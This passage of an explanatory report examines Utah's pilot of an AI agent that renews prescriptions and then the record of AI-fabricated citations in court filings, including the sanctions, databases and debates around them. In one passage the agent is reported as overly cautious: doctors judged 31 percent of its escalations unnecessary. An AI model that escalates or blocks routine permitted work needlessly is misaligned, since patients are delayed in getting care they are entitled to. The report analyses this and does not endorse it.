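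A more basic fault is that the original agreement requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the agent and how often the agent approves a request, but sets no passing mark for either rate. The IDx-DR investigators set their passing marks in advance. The office now describes a numeric agreement rate as an ordinary condition for moving to lighter review. That condition should have been in the original agreement, because a state that has publicly launched a programme has some reason to find its results acceptable.

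### The medical board asks the state to stop

The Utah Medical Licensing Board found out about the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The eleven of its fourteen members who signed argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

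The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had vetted the proposal before launch. They saw no need for a suspension because the pilot was in phase one, when a doctor reviewed every decision. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and invited it to review the data with them.

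This was a fair answer about the patients using the service in April. But the board was objecting to a plan for the doctors to step back later, and the state's reason for continuing will no longer apply to any group of drugs that leaves phase one. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the board in May and warned that even a doctor who reviews every case may end up approving the agent's decisions without scrutiny. It wanted records of when clinicians overrule the agent. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards. By then the office and the board had formed a joint working group.

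Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, said in an Associated Press report that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. This may be the most damaging criticism. Doctronic's only published study compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, where the leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent of cases. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe. The company could have run its agent on a thousand past renewal requests without exposing anyone to risk. The argument for learning from live use is that it can show what other methods can't, so it doesn't justify skipping a test like that.

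The agreement also lacks a comparison group, such as similar patients who renew through their usual clinic, so the pilot can't test the office's main argument, that the agent does no worse than existing services. Daniel Aaron of the University of Utah's law school wanted the state to suspend and redesign the programme, partly so that it would produce usable long-term information, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Doctronic answered that it was taking part in the process as the state had designed it.

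### Three options for medical records

The office took up the criticism in its memorandum of 6 May 2026, which asks whether the agent should have access to a patient's medical record from their ordinary doctor. It considers three options:

- **Option A** would require it. The agent could renew a drug only after retrieving the record or after the patient had a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician, who would start a new record.
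- **Option B** would encourage it. Doctronic would have to recommend one of these steps on the patient's first or second visit, but the patient could decline and give a reason.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot as it was.

The office recommended option B because it worried that option A would shut out the people the pilot is meant to help. It cites a figure that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and many of them may have no useful record to retrieve. The concern is reasonable, although the free video visit in option A would help those willing to accept one.

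The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also argued that option A would add little safety, because Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs already excludes those "requiring routine laboratory monitoring". Anyone can check this against Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, and it is wrong on any ordinary reading. The list includes the following drugs:

| Drug | Use | What a doctor needs from the laboratory |
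|---|---|---|
| Levothyroxine | Underactive thyroid | Thyroid hormone levels, to set the dose |
| Metformin | Diabetes | Kidney function |
| Spironolactone | Heart failure, high blood pressure | Potassium and kidney function |
| Sacubitril-valsartan | Heart failure | Potassium and kidney function |
| Apixaban | Preventing strokes and clots | Kidney function |

Spironolactone, for example, can raise potassium enough to disturb the heart's rhythm, often before the patient feels anything, so asking about symptoms can't replace the blood test. The memorandum itself mentions kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins (cholesterol drugs), several of which are on the list.

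The office may have meant only that the list leaves out warfarin and lithium, drugs for which patients need frequent blood tests because a safe dose is close to a harmful one. That is true, but it doesn't show that a medical record would add little for the drugs that remain. The office would have done better to decide drug by drug, because some, such as hay fever tablets, can be renewed without a kidney test.

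### What the office proposed for riskier drugs, and what changed

The office did propose specific restrictions for a few drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the agent would ask before each refill about signs of bleeding, symptoms of a bleed in the brain, new painkillers or aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first refill would last 30 days. A doctor would see the patient at about day 90 and review the case twice a year after that. The agent could release the drug only with current laboratory results on file.

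These conditions are sensible, and the last one comes close to option A for the drugs it covers. But they omit ticagrelor, which Doctronic also lists among its blood thinners and which carries the same kind of bleeding risk as clopidogrel.

The office also wanted doctors to see people who take the steroid prednisone long term, and wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone. Based on the public record, only one of the memorandum's proposals, the removal of flecainide, has clearly taken effect.

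| Proposal of May 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Remove flecainide | Removed, along with butalbital, a headache drug the memorandum does not discuss |
| Option B on medical records | Not among the contract changes that the office lists |
| Screening, visits and tests for blood thinners | Not among the contract changes that the office lists |
| Visits for long-term steroids; blood test for chlorthalidone | Not among the contract changes that the office lists |
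| Remove Doctronic's liability disclaimers | The office now describes a ban on broad disclaimers, but researchers still reported restrictive terms in August |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists only the per-group rule and the removal of the two drugs as changes to the contract. Doctronic may have adopted some of the other safeguards without changing the contract, but a patient on apixaban has no easy way to find out.

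### The results so far

After about three months, the office said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to it. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its agent and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the agent found possible vulnerabilities, which the office judged to pose little danger to ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

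The first detailed figures cover five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

Doctronic prefers to cite 97 percent agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare, when the first doctor did not approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it, and the company counted the renewal as appropriate if either of them approved. The second doctor approved about two-thirds of these renewals. A second opinion is reasonable because doctors disagree with one another, but as described, only renewals that the first doctor did not approve received one. A second review of the other renewals might have gone against the agent,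 so 97 percent is a generous estimate.

Two other limits matter more. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If that information left out a failing kidney, the reviewer would have missed it too and agreed with the agent.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises later figures, which cover January to September 2026. Of 2,317 refill requests, the agent completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the agent over safety concerns. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, which Doctronic had reported to the state, and KUER, a public radio station, published them on 22 October.

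Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is about a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that recommends renewal in 72 percent of cases. The 72 percent may leave out people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. Whatever the reason, the service has so far relieved doctors of much less work than its promoters hoped. If only renewals that the agent completed count towards the per-group threshold of 250, no more than two groups of drugs could have reached it by September, whereas the original rule could have let the whole list move to phase two.

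The 13 safety flags are harder to interpret. If doctors reviewed about 600 renewals, the rate is a little over 2 percent. In phase one, a doctor could stop such a renewal before it reached the pharmacy, but in phase two the pharmacist would be the last person able to catch it. The company also reports no adverse events, but it can report only the harm it hears about, and a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never mention who renewed the prescription. The state has begun to check the company's figures using ten volunteer clinicians, which is better than relying on the company's word but less rigorous than a professional audit.

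The agent may also change. Doctors judged 31 percent of its escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, says the company can tune it to approve more. The office says it is in no hurry for the company to do so. A tuned agent would approve drugs for some patients whom the current one refers to a doctor, so the existing reviews would be weaker evidence of its safety.

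### Who answers for a wrong renewal

In May, the office found a statement in Doctronic's terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Other terms disclaimed a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Since a renewal costs $4, nearly every patient would face the $200 limit. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the other two terms lifted for renewals, because it believed that a company whose agent makes a doctor's decision should accept a doctor's exposure to lawsuits.

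Under the firmer rules the office now describes, companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must insure themselves against the AI's errors or set aside money to cover them. Doctronic has malpractice insurance. But a critique by Jaiswal and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 31 August 2026 and also summarised by Nonalgorithmic, reported terms that still denied the relationship, capped damages and required each patient to go to arbitration alone. A court might refuse to enforce such terms because the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, points out in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out who is liable in cases like these.

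Jaiswal and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary renewal, where a patient can identify the doctor, the licensing board and the insurer. In Utah, responsibility could fall on the developer, a contracted doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms. The office answers that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name and that the usual licensing standards still apply to that doctor. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a doctor who is only the named prescriber for a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. The patient can still sue, but the doctor's licence is at little risk.

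The agreement also exempts the agent from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic must log the agent's decisions for review, so the evidence should exist, but an injured patient may still struggle to obtain it.

The paper's clinical objection concerns the escalation rules meant to protect patients once doctors step back. It reports finding no evidence in the public documents that the agent can see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and argues that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." This is the best argument for option A, at least for the drugs in the table above.

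### From refills to diagnosis

Utah has widened the experiment. Legion Health and August AI also have agreements to renew existing prescriptions, in Legion's case for some psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health's agent is allowed to diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams and gels, and Expect Fitness is allowed to assess people and give them physical therapy exercises. Bruce reported in October that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (*Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

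Supervision before launch has become stricter. Independent clinicians and the medical board's working group now review proposals, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says outside evaluators it approves will also vet new ones on clinical and technical grounds. According to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Mello had complained that Utah planned no independent evaluation of Doctronic's system after deployment. Vetting proposals doesn't address that complaint, because it happens before there are results to evaluate, but the volunteer review of Doctronic's data comes closer.

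Mello considers most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk and worries more about scope creep, in which approval of one narrow use leads quickly to much broader ones. The move from renewals to diagnosis within a year seems to support her concern. But diagnosis is not always more dangerous than renewal. The office says it is less willing to test an agent where a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo. By that rule, Nolla's acne pilot is a better place to test an agent than Doctronic's renewals of blood thinners, because the wrong cream may irritate skin for a few weeks, while a mistake with a blood thinner can cause a fatal brain bleed.

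## Law: the case for a lawyer who answers for every filing

Courts hold the lawyer who signed a brief responsible when an agent puts a false citation into it, whereas it is still unclear who is responsible when Utah's agent renews the wrong drug. Lawyers may use any research tool, but they must verify the result before they file it.

### What legal agents do

Law firms use agents mainly for research, document review, contracts and drafting. A research agent searches a database of court decisions to answer a lawyer's question, reads the results and writes a memo with citations. A document review agent sorts the thousands of emails that the two sides in a lawsuit exchange, and marks those that are relevant or that a client may keep confidential. A contract agent compares a draft with the terms the client usually accepts and proposes changes. Agents also draft letters, briefs and other court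 papers.

Some lawyers use general products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Others use products made for the profession, such as CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, or Protégé from its competitor LexisNexis.

An agent may run dozens of searches without asking anyone, but a lawyer has to authorise the filing, which, unlike a search, changes the case. That requirement puts the filing at level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale. Most of what is publicly known about legal agents' errors comes from filings, because judges and opponents read them. An error in a contract can go unnoticed for years, until the parties have a dispute.

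### One question, from the partner's desk to the memorandum

Suppose a company wants to cancel a contract because its supplier delivered a month late. A partner at the company's law firm asks a junior lawyer whether the company can cancel, and the junior lawyer asks an AI agent.

Errors can start with the question. If the junior forgets to mention that the company accepted earlier late deliveries without complaint, the agent may correctly answer a question that leaves out a key fact. During the search, it may miss the leading decision or find one that a higher court has since overruled. When it reads a decision, it may mistake an argument the court rejected for the court's ruling.

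Fabricated citations arise during drafting. A language model produces text that is likely in its context, so it can produce a case name or quotation that looks right but has no source. Connecting the model to a real database makes this less common, but researchers still measure substantial error rates in products that do this. The last chance for error comes when the partner copies the memorandum into a brief, assuming that the junior opened the cases.

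UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) lists the four categories Lexis plans to use when it flags fabrications: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real citation, a fictional quotation from a real case, and a fictional holding (the legal point a court decided) attributed to a real case. A database search exposes an invented case in seconds, but someone has to read the decision to catch an invented holding. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a brief cited pages 295 and 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. The decision was real, but it did not contain the statement the brief attributed to it.

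A junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons made a simpler mistake in the English insolvency case *Cork v Smith*. The junior asked an AI what the insolvency rules provided instead of reading them, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026). The AI invented a Rule 12.37(5) that gave the court a convenient power. It warned that its answer might be inaccurate, but nobody checked the rule against the legislation before it went to court. The judge criticised a partner and another solicitor for not checking the junior's work, and found that the firm had misused AI twice in the same matter, according to So's *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons* (2026).

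### Why the tool needs no approval

The best argument for making a lawyer answer for every filing is that a lawyer can check a citation with little effort and near certainty. A lawyer who opens the cited decision can usually see within minutes whether the quotation is there, and has the training to judge whether the case supports the argument. Few patients can check a medical agent's work.

Approval would also be hard to carry out. A regulator would have to test each product on many areas of law in fifty states, where new court decisions keep changing the right answers. Lawyers could still ask an ordinary chatbot that nobody had approved for legal work.

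The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions called the AI Hallucination Cases database. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the list in October and found 587 US entries involving a lawyer, of which only 117 named the tool. About 57 of these named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. A firm therefore can't solve the problem by banning ChatGPT, though the figures don't show which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each. In *United States v. Farris*, where a lawyer had used CoCounsel, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

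The rule is practical because a judge can apply it without finding out which tool caused the error. It also gives the client someone to hold responsible. The client can sue the lawyer, and the state can take away the lawyer's licence. Doctronic, by contrast, tried in its terms of service to limit what an injured patient could recover.

All of this depends on the lawyer actually doing the check, and reading every case uses up some of the time the agent saved.

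### What the signature means

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to papers filed in civil cases in federal trial courts. By signing or filing a paper, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have, or are likely to have, supporting evidence. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." An honest mistake after such an inquiry doesn't break the rule, but it is hard to call an inquiry reasonable if the lawyer never opened a case that the paper cites.

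A judge who finds a violation may order a penalty, payment of the other side's fees or another measure, but only to the extent needed to deter a repetition. The lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility. The rule also covers people who represent themselves, although they have no law licence that could be taken away.

Each state also sets professional duties for lawyers, and most states base them on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. The association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, explains how these duties apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it is the natural starting point for a US firm writing an AI policy. Four of the duties it covers matter most here.

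- **Competence.** Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and can't do, though they needn't become experts. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who has compared an AI's summaries with a sample of contracts, and found them accurate, may not have to read every other contract in the set.
- **Candour.** Lawyers must not make false statements to a court and must correct those they have made. Before filing, they have to check an AI's output for invented authorities, misstatements of law and misleading arguments. They must also look for binding decisions against their client that the AI left out.
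- **Confidentiality.** Some tools learn from what users enter and could reveal it to others. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.
- **Supervision.** Managers must set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them. The duty extends to outside suppliers.

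The first of these leaves room for delegation, because a lawyer can test a sample instead of reviewing every item. Sampling makes sense for sorting contracts but is much less suitable for the citations in a brief. There are perhaps thirty, so a lawyer can check them all, and one false citation can discredit the rest.

Some courts have considered more specific rules. UNC Law Library reports that the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 to require verification in filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it. Clio, which sells software to law firms, argues in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* that rules written for AI will become outdated and that the existing duty to supervise is enough. Florida's wording mostly avoids this problem because it covers any false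 citation, whatever produced it. But it probably won't stop the worst offenders, since a lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases can just as easily sign a statement that they exist.

### England and Wales

Lawyers in England and Wales follow the same principle, with potentially harsher penalties. In the leading decision, *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court confirmed that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that those who put false authorities before a court risk referral to their regulator or, in serious cases, contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison. According to the law firm CMS's account of a later case, *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, the court signalled that any lawyer connected with such material runs these risks, even one who was not paid or named as its author.

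Solicitor News describes a solicitor who filed documents without verifying a paralegal's research. The judge called this "inexcusable" but declined to start contempt proceedings.

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence." The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Checking citations can't catch an error like this, because the AI produced evidence.

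*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), covers 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed incidents in the United Kingdom. He provisionally attributes 64 percent to people or companies without a lawyer and 18 percent to lawyers or their teams, with the rest mixed or unclear.

### From *Mata* to the appeals courts

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline couldn't find them, the lawyers stood by them and filed what they presented as the text of the decisions. On 22 June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. He objected to the lawyers' conduct, including their "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court," but wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper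 about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool" (quoted by Relativity, a legal software company).

Castel attached one of the fake decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis loaded the fake decision's full text into their databases, with working links to other fake cases. The companies fixed the error within days, but it shows how easily a fake case can spread once it appears in an official document.

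*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which began as a family dispute over an Oregon winery, is one of the most expensive cases so far. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' side filed three briefs over five months with 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. After the other side exposed the errors, the plaintiffs' lawyers removed the fake cases but left the legal claims that had relied on them, which the judge called a coverup.

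Vaquill breaks down the $110,204.38 total. The judge charged the lead lawyer $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fabricated quotation, $15,500 in all. The defendants' fees made up the other $94,704.38. The lead lawyer had to pay 85 percent of those fees. The local lawyer, whose job was to help an out-of-state colleague follow the court's rules, had to pay the other 15 percent for not taking a meaningful part.

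The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. Rule 11 barred him from fining the clients for their lawyers' legal arguments, but he found that one plaintiff shared responsibility because she had often represented herself in court and had probably drafted the briefs with AI. The judge called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume," the ABA Journal reported, but it is still a good example of a lawyer signing filings without really reviewing them.

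Federal appeals courts also punished lawyers in 2026, and several trial courts went beyond fines. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, Vaquill and Mealey's' *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026) report these consequences:

| Case | Court | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | Fifth Circuit | $2,500 penalty |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Sixth Circuit | $15,000 from each lawyer, plus double costs and more than $30,000 in the other side's fees |
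| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Ninth Circuit | $2,500 from each of two lawyers; six-month suspension from practice before that court |
| *Rivera v. Triad Properties* | Northern Alabama | Removal from the case; three-month suspension from that court; more than $47,000 in fees |
| *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort* | Southern Alabama | More than $55,000 in fees; referral to the state bar with a recommendation to find the lawyer incompetent to practise |
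| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | Northern Mississippi | Removal of all four lawyers; two-year bar for two of them; $8,000 in fines |

The amounts differ partly because of what the lawyers did after someone noticed the errors. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made a similar remark in *Lnu*. This policy is sensible because a lawyer who admits an error early saves everyone else the work of proving it.

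By contrast, an Ohio lawyer submitted 1,395 pages of other decisions when a federal judge told her to produce four cases that nobody could find, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely on 24 November, in part for neglecting clients and other misconduct.

In *Withers*, a fee dispute between a lawyer and a Mississippi city, both sides filed invented citations. Judge Sharion Aycock blamed their "practice of blindly relying on technology," the Mississippi Free Press reports. Opposing lawyers are much less likely to catch invented citations if they rely on AI in the same way.

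### When the firm or the opponent should have caught it

Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, one of the largest US law firms, first denied and later admitted using AI in a hospital's bankruptcy case in Alabama. The firm repaid more than $55,000 in fees and in September 2025 adopted a policy requiring someone to check the citations in every brief. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) reports that the judge reprimanded the lawyer responsible, who had left, but did not sanction the firm.

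On 3 December, another federal judge reprimanded the firm's lawyers in a different case for citations that did not support their points, and warned them against filing AI-hallucinated ones. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) treats this as a sign that the policy was failing. That may be right, depending on whether the lawyers filed the faulty brief before or after September. Opponents have since accused the firm of false citations in a third case, but have not established that AI was involved.

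A policy that nobody follows does not satisfy the duty to supervise. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a federal court in California held that a supervising lawyer should at minimum "read and understand the content of all pleadings" and check the citations. Charlotin's database lists the tool in that case as CoCounsel. Courts are more lenient with lawyers who had little chance to check. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but did not fine the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

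Judges have also begun to criticise lawyers who miss an opponent's false citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes several examples. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award the other side its fees, partly because that side hadn't alerted the court to them. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's cases, but imposed no sanction because the lawyer had cited no false ones himself.

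When a man sought shared custody of a dog, his former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases. The man's own lawyer didn't notice they were fake and repeated them in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on the fake cases, but held that the man had forfeited that objection because of his own lawyer's conduct.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls sanctions against lawyers whose own filings are accurate "somewhat of a slippery slope." He has a point, because their clients have to pay for the extra work of checking the other side's cases. But a lawyer can hardly answer an argument without reading the main cases behind it, so a basic check adds little to work the client is already paying for. The lawyer in the dog case did much worse than miss an error, since she put the fake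 cases into her own document.

### Whether the penalties work

The latest total in Charlotin's database is 2,334 cases worldwide, as of 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed AI use in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to count every false citation, and many entries record only a warning. When Vaquill analysed the list, people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US entries.

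Critics of the profession's rule can point to the rising numbers among lawyers. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October, by which time every US lawyer had had ample opportunity to hear about *Mata*. The penalties may also be too small to deter. Most entries record no payment, and among the 158 US lawyer entries that record more than a token amount, the median sum, including fee awards, is $3,000.

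Defenders reply that the count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. If lawyers made 100,000 such filings in 2025 and 300,000 in 2026, the 207 and 361 cases would mean that the rate fell from about 2.1 to 1.2 per thousand. If the number of filings grew only to 120,000, the rate would have risen to about 3 per thousand. Both are possible, so the rising count doesn't prove that penalties have failed.

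For the same reason, it can't show that errors are rare. Clio divides the about 40 million US cases filed since 2023 by the number with documented hallucinations and gets one per 41,000 cases. But many of those 40 million probably involved no AI, and the documented cases include only errors that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about.

The worldwide count has recently started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The fall is uncertain because he adds many decisions late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. The current figures imply that the database now holds about 940 decisions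 from before 2026, roughly a third more. A similar addition to the third quarter of 2026 would raise that quarter's count to about 500. If the fall is real, it could also reflect more careful lawyers or judges who no longer write about each case.

Courts could get better evidence by checking a random sample of filings, including those that nobody has challenged. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, discuss software that could do part of this work. It would be well suited to finding citations to cases that don't exist. Somebody would still have to read the real cases to see whether they support the argument. Lawyers would also have to disclose which filings they prepared with AI before anyone could calculate a rate for those filings.

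## Law: the case for serving people without a lawyer

A lawyer's duty to check every filing protects people who have a lawyer, but most people with a civil legal problem, such as an eviction, a debt or a custody dispute, deal with it alone. For them, the alternative to an agent is often no help at all, which is the main argument for letting agents serve the public directly.

### How much help people get now

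In the United States, people accused of a crime have a right to a lawyer even if they can't pay. People in civil cases generally don't, even when they could lose their home. The Legal Services Corporation (2022), the country's largest funder of civil legal aid, measured the result in two ways.

It first hired NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to survey more than 5,000 adults in late 2021. Of these, 2,003 had household incomes at or below 125 percent of the federal poverty level. This group received no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of the problems that had substantially affected their lives in the past year. They had sought legal help for only 25 percent of these problems.

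The legal aid organisations that the Legal Services Corporation funds also recorded the requests they received over four weeks that autumn. From these records, the Corporation estimated that low-income Americans bring these organisations 1.9 million eligible problems a year. The organisations give no help, or too little, with 71 percent of them, or about 1.4 million.

The 71 percent is better evidence of a shortage of lawyers than the 92 percent, because it covers only people who asked for help, while the 92 percent includes many who never did. Lack of money explains only part of the 92 percent, since even people with incomes at least four times the poverty level went without enough help for 78 percent of their substantial legal problems. An agent might reach some people who would never call a lawyer, but the survey predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how many.

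People without lawyers already use AI for legal work. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18 percent of court filings by people representing themselves. The results vary widely. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to beat the supplier SSE in a dispute over a defunct electricity meter. *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (Lee, 2026) describes a 300-page ChatGPT skeleton argument, a document meant to be a short outline of a party's case.

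### The ban on unauthorised practice

Every US state now restricts the practice of law to people with a licence, with some exceptions. Kalish recounts that an 1842 New Hampshire law let any citizen over 21 practise. But in *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois supreme court refused a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, and described the licensing rule as protecting clients from the "unskillfulness of pretenders." In 1917 Illinois also banned corporations from providing legal services. By then companies were competing with lawyers for business, so the ban protected lawyers as well as their clients.

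The protection for clients is still valuable. People who receive bad legal advice often can't recognise it, and they may learn that they missed a deadline only when a judge dismisses their claim. A licensed lawyer must also keep clients' secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, and can lose the licence for failing to do so.

Anyone may give legal information, such as how many days a tenant has to answer an eviction claim. Legal advice applies the law to one person's facts, for instance by telling a tenant to argue that her landlord gave notice too late. States differ on where information ends and advice begins.

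Suppose this tenant uploads her lease and the court papers to an agent. The agent tells her the deadline, which is information. It then works out that the notice was a week short and chooses that defence over a complaint about the broken heating, which is advice. Finally, it writes her answer to the court and files it. An unlicensed friend who did all this for her would be breaking the law in most states, even without charging. The tenant may do every step herself because the ban exempts people who represent themselves.

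In law, an agent can cross into unauthorised practice at A1, merely by recommending what a particular person should do. This line therefore comes earlier than the one that matters most in medicine, the step from A2 to A3.

### Garfield AI

England and Wales are more permissive about advice, but only authorised people and firms may conduct litigation. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, or SRA, which regulates solicitors there, solved this problem for one company by making it a law firm. In May 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield AI, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how a claim proceeds:

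1. The user uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor appears to be solvent.
2. The user chooses a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, and checks the facts in the letter before it goes out.
3. Garfield reads the debtor's reply, asks the user for any missing information and drafts a response.
4. If the debtor still doesn't pay, Garfield can issue a claim. It can then apply for judgment if the debtor ignores the claim, or respond to the defence.
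5. For a trial, it prepares the bundle of documents and a skeleton argument.

The SRA does not allow Garfield to propose case law, so there is little risk that it will invent a precedent. Garfield must also get the client's approval before taking each step. The SRA holds named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and it requires the firm to carry insurance.

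The client's approval is a weaker protection than a lawyer's would be. A plumber can notice that an invoice has the wrong date but probably not that a letter concedes a legal point. According to *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), the founder, Philip Young, says that a lawyer also checks the documents the language model helps write and that fixed rules have overall control. UpDoc's medical product has a similar design.

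Young has planned from the start to replace these checks with sampling. He told Thomas that lawyers now rarely change anything and that the human reviewer "might be more a risk factor than a benefit." The lawyers may be making few changes because the drafts are good or because they have stopped looking closely. Independent lawyers could find out which by rechecking a random sample of approved documents.

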